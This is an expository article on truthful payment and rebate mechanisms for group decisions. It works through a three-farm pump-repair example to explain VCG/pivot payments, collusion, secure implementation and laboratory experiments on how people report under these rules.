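# Truthful payment and rebate mechanisms for repeated group contribution

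## Private values, shared benefits and what a payment rule must achieve

Truthful payment and rebate mechanisms are rules for groups that must decide, often repeatedly, on something that benefits every member, when members know only their own benefit. Members send messages, usually a number for what the thing is worth to them, and the rule uses those messages to determine a group decision and a payment for each member. Some of the money may go back to the members as a rebate. The aim is to set the payments so that each member does best by being honest, or by contributing enough. These mechanisms are part of mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and works back to rules that would produce it. Many of the field's rules descend from the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

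Suppose three farms share a pump that needs a repair costing 30 each month, which they split equally at 10 each. Each month, a working pump is worth either 20 or 4 to each farm, with equal probability. Each farm knows its own value but not the others', and values are independent across farms and months. A farm's net value, its benefit minus its preset share of the cost, is therefore +10 (a "high" farm) or −6 (a "low" farm). The efficient decision maximizes the sum of the three net values, which is zero if the farms skip the repair.

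| High farms | Chance | Sum of net values if they repair | Efficient decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 30 | repair |
| 2 | 3/8 | 14 | repair |
| 1 | 3/8 | −2 | skip |
| 0 | 1/8 | −18 | skip |

If the farms always decide efficiently, their expected surplus is 30/8 + 3 × 14/8 = 9 a month, or 3 each. If they repair every month without asking anyone, it is 6 in total. Knowing who needs the water is therefore worth 3 a month to the group, and a rule that loses 3 or more a month to find this out leaves them no better off than not asking.

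### Why asking fails

Suppose each farm names its benefit, the group repairs if the named figures total at least 30, and everyone pays 10 regardless. A farm's payment doesn't depend on the figure it names, so it has no reason to name the right one. If a high farm has two low neighbours, the honest total is 28 and there is no repair. If the high farm names 22 instead of 20, the repair goes ahead, and it gains 10 while its neighbours lose 6 each. A low farm with two high neighbours wants to stop the repair. It can do so only by claiming that the works would harm it by more than 10, which it can do if the rule accepts any number. Because high farms overstate and low farms understate, the total no longer measures the group's benefit.

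Making each farm pay what it names stops farms from overstating their benefit, but it gives high farms a reason to understate it. Suppose the other two farms are honest. A high farm that names 20 pays 20 for a benefit of 20 and gains nothing. If it names 6, the total still reaches 30 unless both neighbours are low, so it gets the water for 6 three times in four, an expected gain of 10.5. The other high farms have the same incentive. If every high farm names 6, the total never exceeds 18, and the pump stays broken even in months when all three farms badly need it.

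In this example, the farms can avoid the problem by taking a majority vote on the repair and sharing its cost equally. High farms vote yes, low farms vote no, and no farm can gain by voting the other way. The repair happens exactly when two or more farms are high. The vote works because two farms on one side always have more at stake than one farm on the other, which isn't true in general. If one farm's benefit were occasionally 40, for a net value of 30, two low neighbours could outvote it and the group would lose a surplus of 18. When it matters how strongly members feel as well as which side they are on, they have to report how much they value the repair, and they are then tempted to misstate it.

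### Withheld contributions

The discussion so far assumes that a farm that owes 10 pays 10. If nobody can enforce payment, members may hold back even when they all know exactly what the shared good is worth to everyone, because each member benefits whether or not they pay.

Economists study this with the linear public goods game. In the standard version, which Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used, four players each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a common project. If player i contributes g_i, that player earns

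π_i = 20 − g_i + 0.4 × (g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4).

A token in the project costs its owner 1 and returns 0.4 to each of the four players, for a total of 1.6. If everyone gives everything, each earns 32. If nobody gives, each earns 20. If one player keeps everything while the other three give everything, that player earns 44 and the others earn 24. Each player earns more by keeping their tokens, whatever the others do. This conflict between individual and group earnings arises whenever the factor that multiplies contributions, here 1.6, lies between 1 and the size of the group. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (2026) states this condition for players with equal productivity and for players with unequal productivity.

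People in laboratory experiments contribute some of their endowment. Fischbacher and Gächter had 140 students in Zurich play ten rounds, reshuffling the groups each round so that nobody could build a relationship. Contributions began at about 8 tokens on average and fell in all six sessions, by roughly 0.64 tokens a round. *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference* (Nakagawa, Lefebvre and Stenger, 2022) used the same payoffs with fixed groups of four, and contributions fell from 36% of the endowment in round 1 to 15% in round 5. Part of that steep fall may be because the players knew this phase lasted only five rounds. Contributions in other studies usually start higher, at 40 to 60%.

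Contributions can decline because people each want to give a little less than others do, even without free riders or a slow discovery of self-interest. Fischbacher and Gächter also asked each student to fill in a table showing how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. Real money depended on the answers. Some 55% gave more when others gave more, and 23% gave nothing in any case. The rest followed a hump-shaped pattern or none at all. The typical "conditional cooperator" did not quite match the others. The average table fits a line of about 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 for each token the others give. If contributions start at 8 tokens and follow that line repeatedly, they fall towards 1.7. In the paper's simulations, players who exactly matched what they expected others to give stayed at 8.

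How much people give depends heavily on the setting. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants, varying the group size, the number of rounds, the return per token, whether players could chat and whether the money started out in the common fund. In their first wave, players who could not punish each other gave 73% of their endowment. This average over all rounds doesn't measure the decline in giving from round to round, but it is a reason not to treat giving 8 tokens in 20 as a fact about human nature.

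Hidden values and withheld contributions need different remedies. In the public goods game, the instructions state the value of a token, so a rule that rewards honest reports would not help. In the pump example, if a water board can add 10 to each farm's bill, no farm can withhold its contribution, and the only problem is finding out what the repair is worth. Real groups often have both problems at once.

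### Four demands on a payment rule

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper to that year's economics prize, defines a mechanism as a rule that assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. Markets, votes and sealed-bid auctions are all examples. Early work focused on how much information and computation such rules require. According to the Academy, the theory became widely useful only after Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972, which raised the question of whether self-interested people would follow the rules.

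Nearly all of the theory assumes quasilinear payoffs, meaning that a member's payoff equals the value of the decision to that member minus the money the member pays. A high farm that gets its repair and pays 13 in total has a payoff of 20 − 13 = 7. A transfer between farms lowers one farm's payoff by as much as it raises the other's, so the total surplus does not depend on who pays, and a rule can adjust payments to influence behaviour without changing which decision is best. The assumption is a simplification, and it is less realistic when a payment is large relative to what a member owns. Bergemann and Välimäki (2017) note in *Dynamic Mechanism Design* that much less is known about the best rules when people dislike risk or cannot pay beyond some limit.

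Efficiency requires the group to take the efficient decision every time. For the farms, that means repairing when at least two are high and not repairing otherwise. The usual definition covers only the decision and, as Bergemann and Välimäki note in the same survey, leaves out any surplus or deficit of money unless the person running the mechanism counts as part of the group. The three farms could therefore decide efficiently every month and still lose much of their 9 in payments to somebody else.

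A rule is truthful in dominant strategies if honest reporting is best for a member whatever the others report. A farm under such a rule can ignore its neighbours, even if they may be lying or confused. A rule is truthful in the weaker, Bayesian sense if honesty is best on average for a member who expects the others to be honest. Here the farm also has to believe that its neighbours have high values half the time, because the payments are tuned to those odds. If the true odds were nine in ten, honesty might no longer be its best choice.

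Periodic ex post truthfulness applies to decisions made over time. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) uses the term for a rule under which honesty is best in every period, whatever the others' current information, provided they report honestly. A farm does not need to know the odds that its neighbours have high values today, as it does in the Bayesian case, but it must still trust them to be honest now and later. One reason for accepting this condition is that past reports are visible, so a neighbour could respond to a report it disliked in March with a false one in April, and no payment fixed in March can guard against every such plan. The term "periodic" also reflects that a farm may learn something in June that makes it wish it had reported differently in May, even though honesty was best given what anyone knew in May.

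Budget balance requires that payments among members sum to zero, so that no money enters or leaves the group. Weak balance allows a surplus but no deficit. For the farms, the preset shares already cover the 30, so budget balance applies to whatever the rule charges or pays out beyond those shares. Some well-known rules run a surplus, such as the pivot payment, which charges each member for the loss its presence causes the others. Deciding who receives the surplus requires care.

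A payment rule satisfies participation if no member would do better by staying out. The majority vote meets this condition before the farms know their values, because each then expects to gain 3 a month. Once a farm learns that its value is low, it expects to lose 1.5 that month, because one time in four both neighbours are high and it is outvoted, paying 10 for a benefit of 4. A high farm expects to gain 7.5. The vote therefore satisfies participation if farms must commit before they learn their values, but not if they can leave afterwards.

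Participation also depends on what a farm gets if it leaves. If the others can cut off its water, it gets zero. If they cannot, it still benefits from any repair the other two make. Bergemann and Välimäki's 2010 model uses an outside option of this kind, in which the group does what is efficient for those who stay. Two farms facing the whole bill of 30 would repair only when both are high. The absent farm would then get free water one month in four, worth an average of 5 a month if it is high and 1 if it is low. A high farm still prefers to take part, but a low farm has even more reason to stay away.

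The vote gives the farms an efficient decision and a balanced budget, and makes truthfulness a dominant strategy, but it does not ensure willing participation once values are known. Other rules achieve willing participation by letting money leave the group, or balance the budget by requiring only Bayesian truthfulness. The central question of the field is how many of these four properties a group can have together, and under what conditions.

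### What repetition adds

As described so far, the farms' months do not affect one another. The farms have new values each month, a repair lasts one month, and a rule that works in January also works in February. Repetition only means adding up the monthly results. The standard method is to weight later periods by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth of one unit received next period. *Dynamic mechanism design* (Yoon, 2021) explains this in elementary terms. With δ = 0.9, an expected 9 a month forever is worth 90 today.

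In most real arrangements, new information may arrive while the group is still deciding. Take an example from Bergemann and Välimäki's survey, with illustrative numbers. A single object can go to one of two people. One values it at 0.5 for certain. The other will find out next month whether it is worth 1 or nothing to them, with even odds. Allocating it today yields an expected 0.5 whichever person gets it. Waiting yields 1 if the news is good and 0.5 if it is bad, which averages 0.75, or 0.675 in today's terms at δ = 0.9. Waiting is therefore efficient, but to know that, the group needs an honest report of the second person's odds, which nobody can check against a single outcome. According to their 2010 paper, a one-off mechanism can work if all private information is there at the start, but necessarily fails if more arrives later.

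Decisions can also affect later values. In Yoon's set-up, the chance of each value next period depends on this period's value and on what the group does now. Suppose a repair lasted two months and the farms planned to scrap the pump after that. With one high farm and two low ones, the sum for this month alone is −2, so going by the table above they would skip the repair. But repairing now also gives them next month's water at no further cost, worth 36 on average, while waiting gives them only the usual 9. At δ = 0.9, the two-month total is 30.4 if they repair now and 8.1 if they wait. A farm that understates its value this month distorts two months of decisions, and a payment that reflects only this month's effects on the neighbours would undercharge it.

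Members also learn about their own values and about each other. A farm may not know how irrigation affects a new crop until it has run the pump for a season, so the group's choices determine what its members find out. In Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, students formed their expectations by putting a weight of about 0.4 on what others had just contributed and nearly 0.6 on their previous expectations. A rule that looks truthful to a theorist may take many rounds to look truthful to the people using it, and by then their early experience of one another has already shaped how they behave.

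Finally, members who expect to meet again have future benefits to lose. Bergemann and Välimäki remark in their survey that future payoffs in repeated games play the role that money plays in mechanism design. The prospect of losing next year's water can partly replace a fine, and a group without an outside enforcer has to rely on such prospects.

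## Charging each member for its effect on the others

The best-known truthful rule for a single decision charges each member for the loss its report causes the others. Three economists arrived at this idea separately, one studying auctions, one public goods and one the divisions of a company, and their rules share a formula.

### From an auction to a shared decision

In an ordinary sealed-bid sale, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each bidder therefore bids less than the object is worth to it, and has to guess how far its rivals will do the same. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) proposed charging the winner the second-highest bid instead. Suppose an object is worth 10 to a bidder and the best rival bid is 7. Any bid above 7 wins at a price of 7 and gains the bidder 3, while a bid of 6 loses the sale. If the best rival bid is 11,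 a bidder who honestly bids 10 loses the sale, but winning would mean paying 11 for something worth 10. Vickrey noted that the rule also saves bidders the effort of studying the market, so they can concentrate on what the object is worth to them. The argument assumes that bidders do not collude.

The price of 7 is also the loss that the winner causes, because without the winner the object would have gone to the rival, who values it at 7. The losing bidders pay nothing and cause no loss, because the object would have gone to the same person without them. The same charge can apply to any group decision, whether or not there is an object for sale.

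Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, worked out such a charge for goods that everyone shares. A court or government first assigns each person a price per unit, and these prices add up to the unit cost. Each person then reports how much one more unit would be worth to them at every level of provision, and the group provides more of the good until the reported values add up to the unit cost. Clarke treats a person who reports nothing as valuing every unit at the assigned price.

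Each person pays in two parts. The fixed charge is the assigned price times the amount the group would have provided without that person's report. The variable charge covers the units between that amount and the actual one. For each of these units, the person pays the unit's cost minus the value the others report for it. If the person's report reduces provision, the variable charge is negative and the person gets money back.

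Suppose two households hire a night watchman at 10 an hour, and each has an assigned price of 5. Household A values a further hour at 8 minus the number of hours already provided, and household B values it at 10 minus that number. At four hours these values are 4 and 6, which add up to the hourly cost of 10, so the households hire the watchman for four hours.

| Household | Hours without its report | Fixed charge | Variable charge | Total |
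|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 25 | −4.50 | 20.50 |
| B | 3 | 15 | 5.50 | 20.50 |

Each household pays 20.50, which is 0.50 more than half of the bill of 40. That 0.50 is the loss its report causes the other household. A's report cuts the watchman's time from the five hours B prefers to four, and B's report raises it from the three hours A prefers to four. A household can't change its own fixed charge, only the number of hours, and if it overstates its value, it pays more for the extra time than that time is worth to it. Clarke showed that total contributions always equal or exceed the cost.

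*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) considers a company whose head office allocates a scarce resource among divisions, where only a division's manager knows how productive the resource would be there. Each division keeps its own profit, and the head office adds the profit it expects the other divisions to make, based on their managers' messages, and subtracts a fixed fee. A manager's total is then the expected profit of the whole company minus a constant, so every manager wants what is best for the company. An ordinary profit share would have a similar effect, but a manager would earn less whenever a colleague decided badly, and the head office would have to observe the company's actual profit, whereas Groves's payment requires only the messages.

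Groves proved that honest messages are best for a manager who expects the others to be honest and to decide well. According to Holmström's *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979), Groves and Loeb strengthened this result in 1975 by showing that if members can report their values in full, honesty is best whatever the others report.

### The general payment and the proof

Let r_j(d) be the net value that member j reports for decision d, and let d* be the decision with the largest total of reported net values. A Groves payment gives member i the amount

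T_i = Σ_{j≠i} r_j(d*) + h_i(r_−i).

Here r_−i stands for the reports of everyone except i, and a negative T_i means that member i pays. The first term is the value that the others report for the chosen decision. The second term, h_i, can be any amount that doesn't depend on i's own report.

To see why honesty is dominant, let v_i(d) be member i's true net value for decision d. Whatever i reports, its payoff is

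v_i(d*) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(d*) + h_i(r_−i).

Member i's report affects this payoff only by changing d*, so the best decision for i is the one that maximizes v_i(d) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(d). If i reports honestly, r_i equals v_i and the rule maximizes exactly this sum, so no other report can produce a better decision for i. This holds for any reports the other members make, even if they are all false.

The pivot payment is the Groves payment with h_i equal to minus the largest total that the others' reports would allow on their own. Member i then pays

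max_d Σ_{j≠i} r_j(d) − Σ_{j≠i} r_j(d*).

Each member pays the best total the others could have had, minus the total the others actually get. This charge is never negative, so the rule never runs a deficit. Economists usually call the rule the VCG mechanism, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves.

For a yes-or-no decision, the mechanism adds up, for each member, the other members' reported net values. If the group does what that total favours, the member pays nothing. If the member's report reverses the decision, the member is "pivotal" and pays the absolute value of that total. Under Clarke's convention, the calculation without a member sets that member's net value to zero but still counts its preset share of the cost.

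### The three farms

In the pump example, a high farm has a net value of +10 and a low farm −6, and the farms should repair the pump when at least two are high. The table shows the sum of the other two farms' net values for each kind of farm.

| High farms | Chance | Decision | Others' total, for a high farm | Others' total, for a low farm | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | repair | +20 | – | 0 |
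| 2 | 3/8 | repair | +4 | +20 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | skip | −12 | +4 | 8 |
| 0 | 1/8 | skip | – | −12 | 0 |

Farms pay only when exactly one of the three is high. Each low farm then has one high and one low neighbour, whose net values add up to +4. Those two would repair without the low farm, but its report prevents the repair, so it pays 4. Both low farms pay this amount, so the rule collects 8 in a month when nobody gets water.

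A low farm still does better by being honest. If it had reported a net value of zero, the repair would have gone ahead, and it would have lost 6 instead of 4. The lies that were profitable when the farms simply added up their figures now lose money. A high farm with two low neighbours can force a repair by reporting 22 instead of 20, but it pays 12 for a gain of 10. A low farm with two high neighbours can block the repair by claiming a large enough loss, but it pays 20 to avoid losing 6.

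The rule collects 8 in three months out of eight, or 3 a month on average. The efficient decisions create an average surplus of 9 a month, so a third of it leaves the group and the farms keep 6. They would also get 6 by repairing every month without asking about each other's values, so the pivot payments cancel the whole gain from asking.

The low farms bear the loss. A high farm never pays, so it expects 7.5, the same as under the majority vote. A low farm expects −1.5 under the vote. With the pivot payment, it also pays 4 when it has one high and one low neighbour, which happens half the time, so its expected payoff is −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. A farm that knows it is low would rather stay out, even if that means no water. Before the farms learn their values, each expects 2 a month, so they would all sign up if they had to commit then.

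The vote does better than the pivot payment here because it leads to the same decisions without collecting any money. The vote loses this advantage when two low farms can outvote a neighbour whose net value from a repair is +30. Under the pivot payment, the repair goes ahead and the neighbour pays 12, which leaves the group with 6 of the surplus of 18.

Clarke expected the excess to be very small in most groups. Under some simplifying assumptions about demand, the excess as a fraction of the total cost is

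E = D² / (2(n − 1)),

where n is the number of members and D is the relative gap between a member's assigned price and the value of the last unit to that member. With eleven members and a gap of 10%, the excess is 0.05% of the cost. The formula applies to an amount that the group can adjust in small steps. The farms face an all-or-nothing decision, there are only three of them, and their values lie 60% or 100% away from their shares.

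### Why other truthful rules are hard to find

A truthful and efficient rule that collects less would still have to use a Groves payment. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed this for every rule that is truthful in dominant strategies and always takes the efficient decision. Their proof assumed that members might have any valuation, or at least any continuous one. Holmström showed that the result still holds if the possible valuations are only required to be "smoothly connected", which roughly means that any possible valuation can change gradually into any other without leaving the set. Every convex set of valuations, meaning one that includes all weighted averages of the valuations in it, meets this condition.

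The farms' majority vote is truthful and efficient without any payments, which seems to contradict this. When a farm has one high and one low neighbour, the repair is worth 4 to the others, so a Groves payment must leave the farm with 4 more in money when it reports high than when it reports low. The vote leaves it with the same money either way. The vote is still truthful because a farm has only two possible values. A low farm won't lie for a bonus of less than 6 for reporting high, and a high farm will still tell the truth if the penalty for doing so is less than 10. Any amount between that penalty and that bonus, including zero, keeps both kinds of farm honest.

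Now suppose a farm's net value can be any number from −6 to +10, while the neighbours' total is still +4. The efficient decision is to repair if the farm's own net value is above −4 and to skip otherwise, so a farm at −3.9 must prefer the repair and a farm at −4.1 must prefer to skip it. Only a bonus of exactly 4 for accepting the repair makes the farm's preference switch at −4, and this is the Groves amount.

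Holmström's general proof uses the same idea. Any truthful payment equals the others' reported value plus some remainder. Near an honest report, a slight lie changes the group's total only negligibly, so if the remainder rose or fell with the member's own report, a slight lie would benefit the member. The remainder therefore can't depend on that report, which makes it the term h_i. The argument fails when values are discrete, because slight lies are then impossible. It can also fail when a member's value has a kink at the decision the group would choose, as one of Holmström's examples shows.

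A group that knows its members' values fall at two widely separated levels may do better with a vote. Most groups can't be sure of that, and the 3 a month is what they pay for a rule that also works for values in between. Holmström calls the result negative because Groves payments need not add up to zero. Anyone who wants to return the money and keep truthfulness a dominant strategy can adjust only h_i.

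### Members who supply something

In the farm example, the pivot payment is a charge because the other two farms can choose either decision without the third. A member who contributes something the others lack may receive a payment instead. *Incentive-based Decentralization*, which cites Tideman and Tullock (1976) for the principle, covers both cases. People pay for the loss their choice causes others, or receive the value of the gain it brings to others.

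Suppose the repair crew can reach the pump only across a neighbour's field, and letting it through costs the neighbour 5. In a month with three high farms, the repair is worth 30 to the farms, and without the neighbour they would get nothing, so the neighbour receives 30. None of the farms is pivotal, so they pay nothing beyond their shares, and the 30 has to come from outside the group. The organizer could recover some of it by charging the neighbour a fixed fee, which is part of h_i and does not affect the incentive to report truthfully, but the neighbour will refuse to take part if the fee is too large.

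Vickrey met this problem on a larger scale in the first part of the 1961 paper, where a public agency buys all of a commodity from its suppliers and sells it to all the buyers. For each unit, the agency pays a supplier the price that would have cleared the market if that supplier had stopped at that unit. It charges buyers by the corresponding rule, and both sides have a reason to report honestly. In the smallest case, one seller has a cost of 4 and one buyer has a value of 10. The seller receives 10, the value its presence gives the buyer, and the buyer pays 4, the cost its presence imposes on the seller. The agency loses 6, which is equal to the entire gain from the trade.

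Vickrey doubted that the full scheme could ever justify its cost in public money. The scheme also gives larger suppliers a better average price, so suppliers have a reason to merge. Vickrey found that every cheaper version either relied on outside information about the right price or gave traders a reason to misreport again. The uniqueness results of the 1970s explain why these changes kept failing.

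### Lying together

The dominance proof covers a member acting alone, not a group. Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2018) prove in *Sequential mechanism design* that under any Groves payment, a lie that leaves the decision unchanged also leaves the liar's own payoff unchanged. The lie can still change the others' payments. Vickrey had noticed this in the marketing scheme, where suppliers who misreported their costs away from the market price gained nothing but could raise the payments to other suppliers.

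Suppose that in a month with one high farm and two low ones, both low farms report −20 instead of −6. The total is now 10 − 40 = −30, and the farms skip the repair, which is still the efficient decision. For each low farm, the other two farms' reports total 10 − 20 = −10, so they would skip the repair without it. Neither low farm is pivotal, so each pays nothing and saves 4, and the rule collects nothing instead of 8.

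Each low farm saves money because its partner lies. If one of them reports −6 instead, it still pays nothing, because its partner's −20 is enough to block the repair. The partner then pays 4. A farm therefore neither gains by breaking the agreement nor loses by keeping it. But the two farms need to know each other's values, because a low farm that reports a loss of more than 20 when both neighbours turn out to be high will block the repair and owe 20.

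One farm can also do this openly if the farms report in turn. Suppose the high farm reports first, then the two low farms in turn. The first two reports add up to +4, so the last farm does best to stop the repair. It pays 4 whether it reports −6 or −20, but reporting −20 spares the second farm its payment of 4. Apt and Estévez-Fernández study such sequential rules and give examples in which the best strategies include untrue reports that reduce the members' total payments.

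In these cases the lies only keep money in the group, but such lies can also produce the wrong decision. Suppose the third farm's net value is +30, so that the repair would create a surplus of 18, and both low farms report −40. The group skips the repair, neither low farm is pivotal, and each avoids a loss of 6 without paying a charge. Clarke argued that agreements of this kind would not move the group away from the efficient amount, and that in larger groups the possible savings would be too small to bother with. The first claim is plausible if everyone takes part in the bargaining, including the farm that wants the water, but it fails when two farms make a pact without the third.

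Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, proved that no choice of h_i makes a Groves payment proof against group lies, even if only one coalition of two members can form. Their main aim, though, was to show that Groves payments still resist such manipulation to some degree.

How stable a pact is depends partly on whether honesty is strictly better than lying or only equally good. Under a yes-or-no decision, many lies leave the liar no worse off. When the group chooses an amount, as with the watchman's hours, even a small lie usually shifts the amount and leaves the liar worse off, so each partner has a reason to break the pact. *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (Wagner and Meir, 2023) uses this property in a rule for public budgets. Each resident names a preferred tax per person and a preferred division of the money among services such as schools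 and parks. Under the paper's assumptions, honesty is strictly best for each resident, and the efficient budget is an equilibrium that withstands any agreement all its members would keep.

Their rule also does not assume quasilinear payoffs. Residents may not think of a park in terms of money, but their choice of tax reveals how they weigh public spending against their own wealth, and the rule uses this tradeoff to set the payments. Under further assumptions, the payments approach zero as the population grows. However, the organizer must specify in advance how the benefit of each service tapers off as spending on it rises, which Wagner and Meir acknowledge is the obvious weakness of their model.

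## How people report under the pivot payment

The dominance proof shows that honest reporting is best for each member, but members still have to recognise this. *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods* (Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac, 2000) describes the first well-controlled laboratory tests. The experimenters formed groups of five or ten, privately assigned each person a value for a project, and explained the payment rule. Fewer than 10% of reports were honest, and *The pivotal mechanism revisited* (Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber, 2011) points out that the reports did not become more honest over time. The misreporting did more harm than Attiyeh and colleagues had expected, and they could not explain it. They concluded that the rule did not merit "further practical consideration".

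Saijo and Yamato (2007) quote this verdict in *セキュア遂行* ("Secure Implementation"), a Japanese survey. They add that bidders in laboratory second-price auctions rarely bid their true values either. They argue that if the two best-known truthful rules both fail in practice, the usefulness of the whole field is in doubt.

### Reports that do equally well

Truthful reporting is only weakly dominant under the pivot payment. No other report ever leaves a person better off, but in any given situation many other reports leave them just as well off.

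In the pump example, a high farm has a net value of +10, and its two honest neighbours' net values total +20, +4 or −12. In each case, any report between −4 and +12 leads to the same decision and payment as the honest 10. A low farm can likewise report anything between −20 and −4. A high farm could report 0 every month for years and never do worse than if it had been honest. Reporting 0 would leave it worse off only if the neighbours' total fell between −10 and 0. At −6, for instance, an honest farm would get the repair, pay 6 and gain 4, while a farm reporting 0 would get nothing.

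Kawagoe and Mori (2001), in *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, argued that people miss the dominant strategy because nothing in their experience leads them to the honest report unless they understand the whole payoff structure. The experiment varied how much of that structure people could see. When people received only the rules, 16% of reports were honest. Others played with a range of assigned values, and their reports came closer to the truth. A third group received detailed payoff tables, which list a person's earnings for each combination of reports. In that group 47% of reports were honest, so better information removed only part of the problem.

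### Bad equilibria and secure implementation

A Nash equilibrium is a set of reports from which no member can gain by changing their own report alone. Honest reports form one under the pivot payment, but some others lead to the wrong decision. Suppose all three farms are high and each reports −6. The total is −18, so they skip a pump repair worth 30 to them. If one farm switches to the honest 10, the total is still −2 and they still skip it. No farm pays anything, and none can gain by changing its report alone, so these reports are an equilibrium. The majority vote has the same weakness, because three "no" votes are also an equilibrium.

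Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (1998), in *Secure Implementation*, proposed a stricter standard, under which a rule securely implements a goal if honesty is a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium also produces the intended outcome. The designer then does not need to know whether members work out the dominant strategy or settle into some equilibrium.

They proved that a goal meets this standard exactly when it is truthful in dominant strategies and has what they call the rectangular property. For two members, let f(a, b) be the decision and payments when they report a and b, and let v₁ and v₂ be their true values. If member 1 likes f(a, b) as much as f(v₁, b), and member 2 likes f(a, b) as much as f(a, v₂), the property requires f(a, b) to be the same outcome as f(v₁, v₂). This is necessary because honesty is always a best reply, so a lie that does equally well is also a best reply. Two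 such lies together form an equilibrium, where a secure rule must give the right outcome. The name comes from the four pairs of reports, which are the corners of a rectangle.

The pivot payment lacks this property. So does every efficient rule that is truthful in dominant strategies, if the group chooses among a limited number of options and members may have any valuation. A group deciding yes or no on a repair is in that position. The standard becomes attainable when the group chooses an amount on a continuous scale and each member has a favourite amount. Suppose a member's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen amount and their favourite, the group adopts the average of the two reported favourites, and each member pays the loss that this causes the other according to the other's report. A member whose favourite is 12 then has the payoff

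−[(r₁ − 12)² + (r₂ − 12)²] / 2,

where r₁ is their own report and r₂ the other member's. Reporting 14 costs this member 2 whatever the other does, so honesty is strictly best.

Cason, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2006), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, tested this rule against the pivot payment. They ran one session of each rule in Tokyo, with eight rounds, and one of each at Purdue University, with ten. Each session had 20 people, who played in pairs with a new partner each round. The instructions did not describe either rule, and people saw only payoff tables with 25 choices for each player. They reasoned that a rule that fails under such easy conditions is unlikely to work elsewhere.

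In the pivot treatment, the two players' net values for the project were −6 and 8, for a total of 2. Of the 625 possible combinations of choices, 162 were equilibria in which the project went ahead and 165 were equilibria in which it did not. Both players chose a dominant strategy in 90 of 180 pairs, or 50%. Under the secure rule, where the players' favourite outcomes were 12 and 17, both did so in 146 of 180 pairs, or 81%.

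The gap is large, but the test does not show that bad equilibria cause it. Only one pair in the pivot treatment ended up in a bad equilibrium. Another 60 reached good equilibria without both playing a dominant strategy. The remaining 29 were not in equilibrium, and they account for nearly all of the 30 cases in which the project did not go ahead. Compared with the pivot payment, the secure rule both removes the bad equilibria and makes almost every lie costly, and the results fit the second difference better. Saijo and Yamato note that about nine in ten pairs were in equilibrium in the later rounds of the pivot treatment, so the rule did reasonably well if judged by equilibria instead of honesty.

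They also identify a different reason to avoid the dominant strategy of reporting honestly, which is that it made these pairs poorer. The project was worth 2 to the pair, but the member who wanted it was pivotal and paid a charge of 6, which went outside the group. The pair ended up 4 worse off than if both had reported low values and the project had not gone ahead.

Larger groups may also do better when they choose an amount. In 2006 Healy compared five rules for funding a public good in groups of five. Members knew only their own preferences, and the level of the good could vary continuously. The general VCG form of the pivot payment was the most efficient rule.

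### Pivot payments against simple pledges

The tests so far compare results under the pivotal payment with what theory predicts. *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) compares the pivotal payment with a simpler rule, in which each member pledges an amount. If the pledges cover the cost, the project goes ahead and everyone pays their pledge. Otherwise, nobody pays. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works the same way.

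Pairs of students in Tokyo faced a project costing 20 that was worth 9 to one and 13 to the other. Each had 20 to spend. They played 20 rounds with changing, anonymous partners, and saw payoff tables but no explanation of the rules. Under the pivot payment they split the cost equally, so their net values were −1 and 3. Under the pledge rule, the predicted pledges were 8 and 12, for a gain of 1 each.

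An earlier version of the study, by Homma, Wakayama and colleagues (2017), also included treatments in which the payoff tables did not show the partner's payoffs. The counts in the table here are out of 400 pairs in each treatment.

| Rule | Partner's payoffs | Both made the predicted choice | Project went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot payment | shown | 242 | at least 370 |
| Pledges | shown | 313 | 316 |
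| Pivot payment | hidden | 295 | at least 371 |
| Pledges | hidden | 93 | 103 |

Pledges worked well when members could see each other's payoffs. When payoffs were hidden, the project went ahead under pledges in only a quarter of the pairs, while the pivot payment did as well as before. Clarke and Groves designed their payments for hidden payoffs, so the rows with hidden payoffs are the fairer test of the rule.

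The 2017 and 2018 versions of this study seem to disagree about whether the pivot payment leads to better decisions when payoffs are visible. The 2017 paper found no significant difference, while the 2018 paper, using the same data, found that the pivot payment was significantly better. The 2017 paper compared the treatments one round at a time, with only 20 pairs per treatment, and such small comparisons often miss a real difference. The 2018 paper pooled all the rounds in a regression, but it grouped its standard errors by session, and with four sessions its very small p-values deserve some caution.

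The abstract of the published article, by Homma, Iba and colleagues (2022), again reports no significant difference, but for new treatments in which the instructions explained the rules in words, with worked examples and a comprehension test. The pivot payment is still significantly better in the payoff-table results, which are reprinted in the appendix. All the versions report that when payoffs were visible, pledges left the members with more money and were less likely to leave anyone worse off than without the project.

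The rule's charges explain that result. Under the pivot payment, the member who valued the project at 9 paid 10 for it, and so lost 1 whenever it went ahead. The other member paid 10 minus the first member's report. Because reports were whole numbers, choosing between 8 and 9 never affected the first member's own earnings. But a report of 9 cost the other member 1, and a report of 8 cost them 2, which wiped out the pair's entire gain. People in the first member's role reported 8 in 224 cases and 9 in 72.

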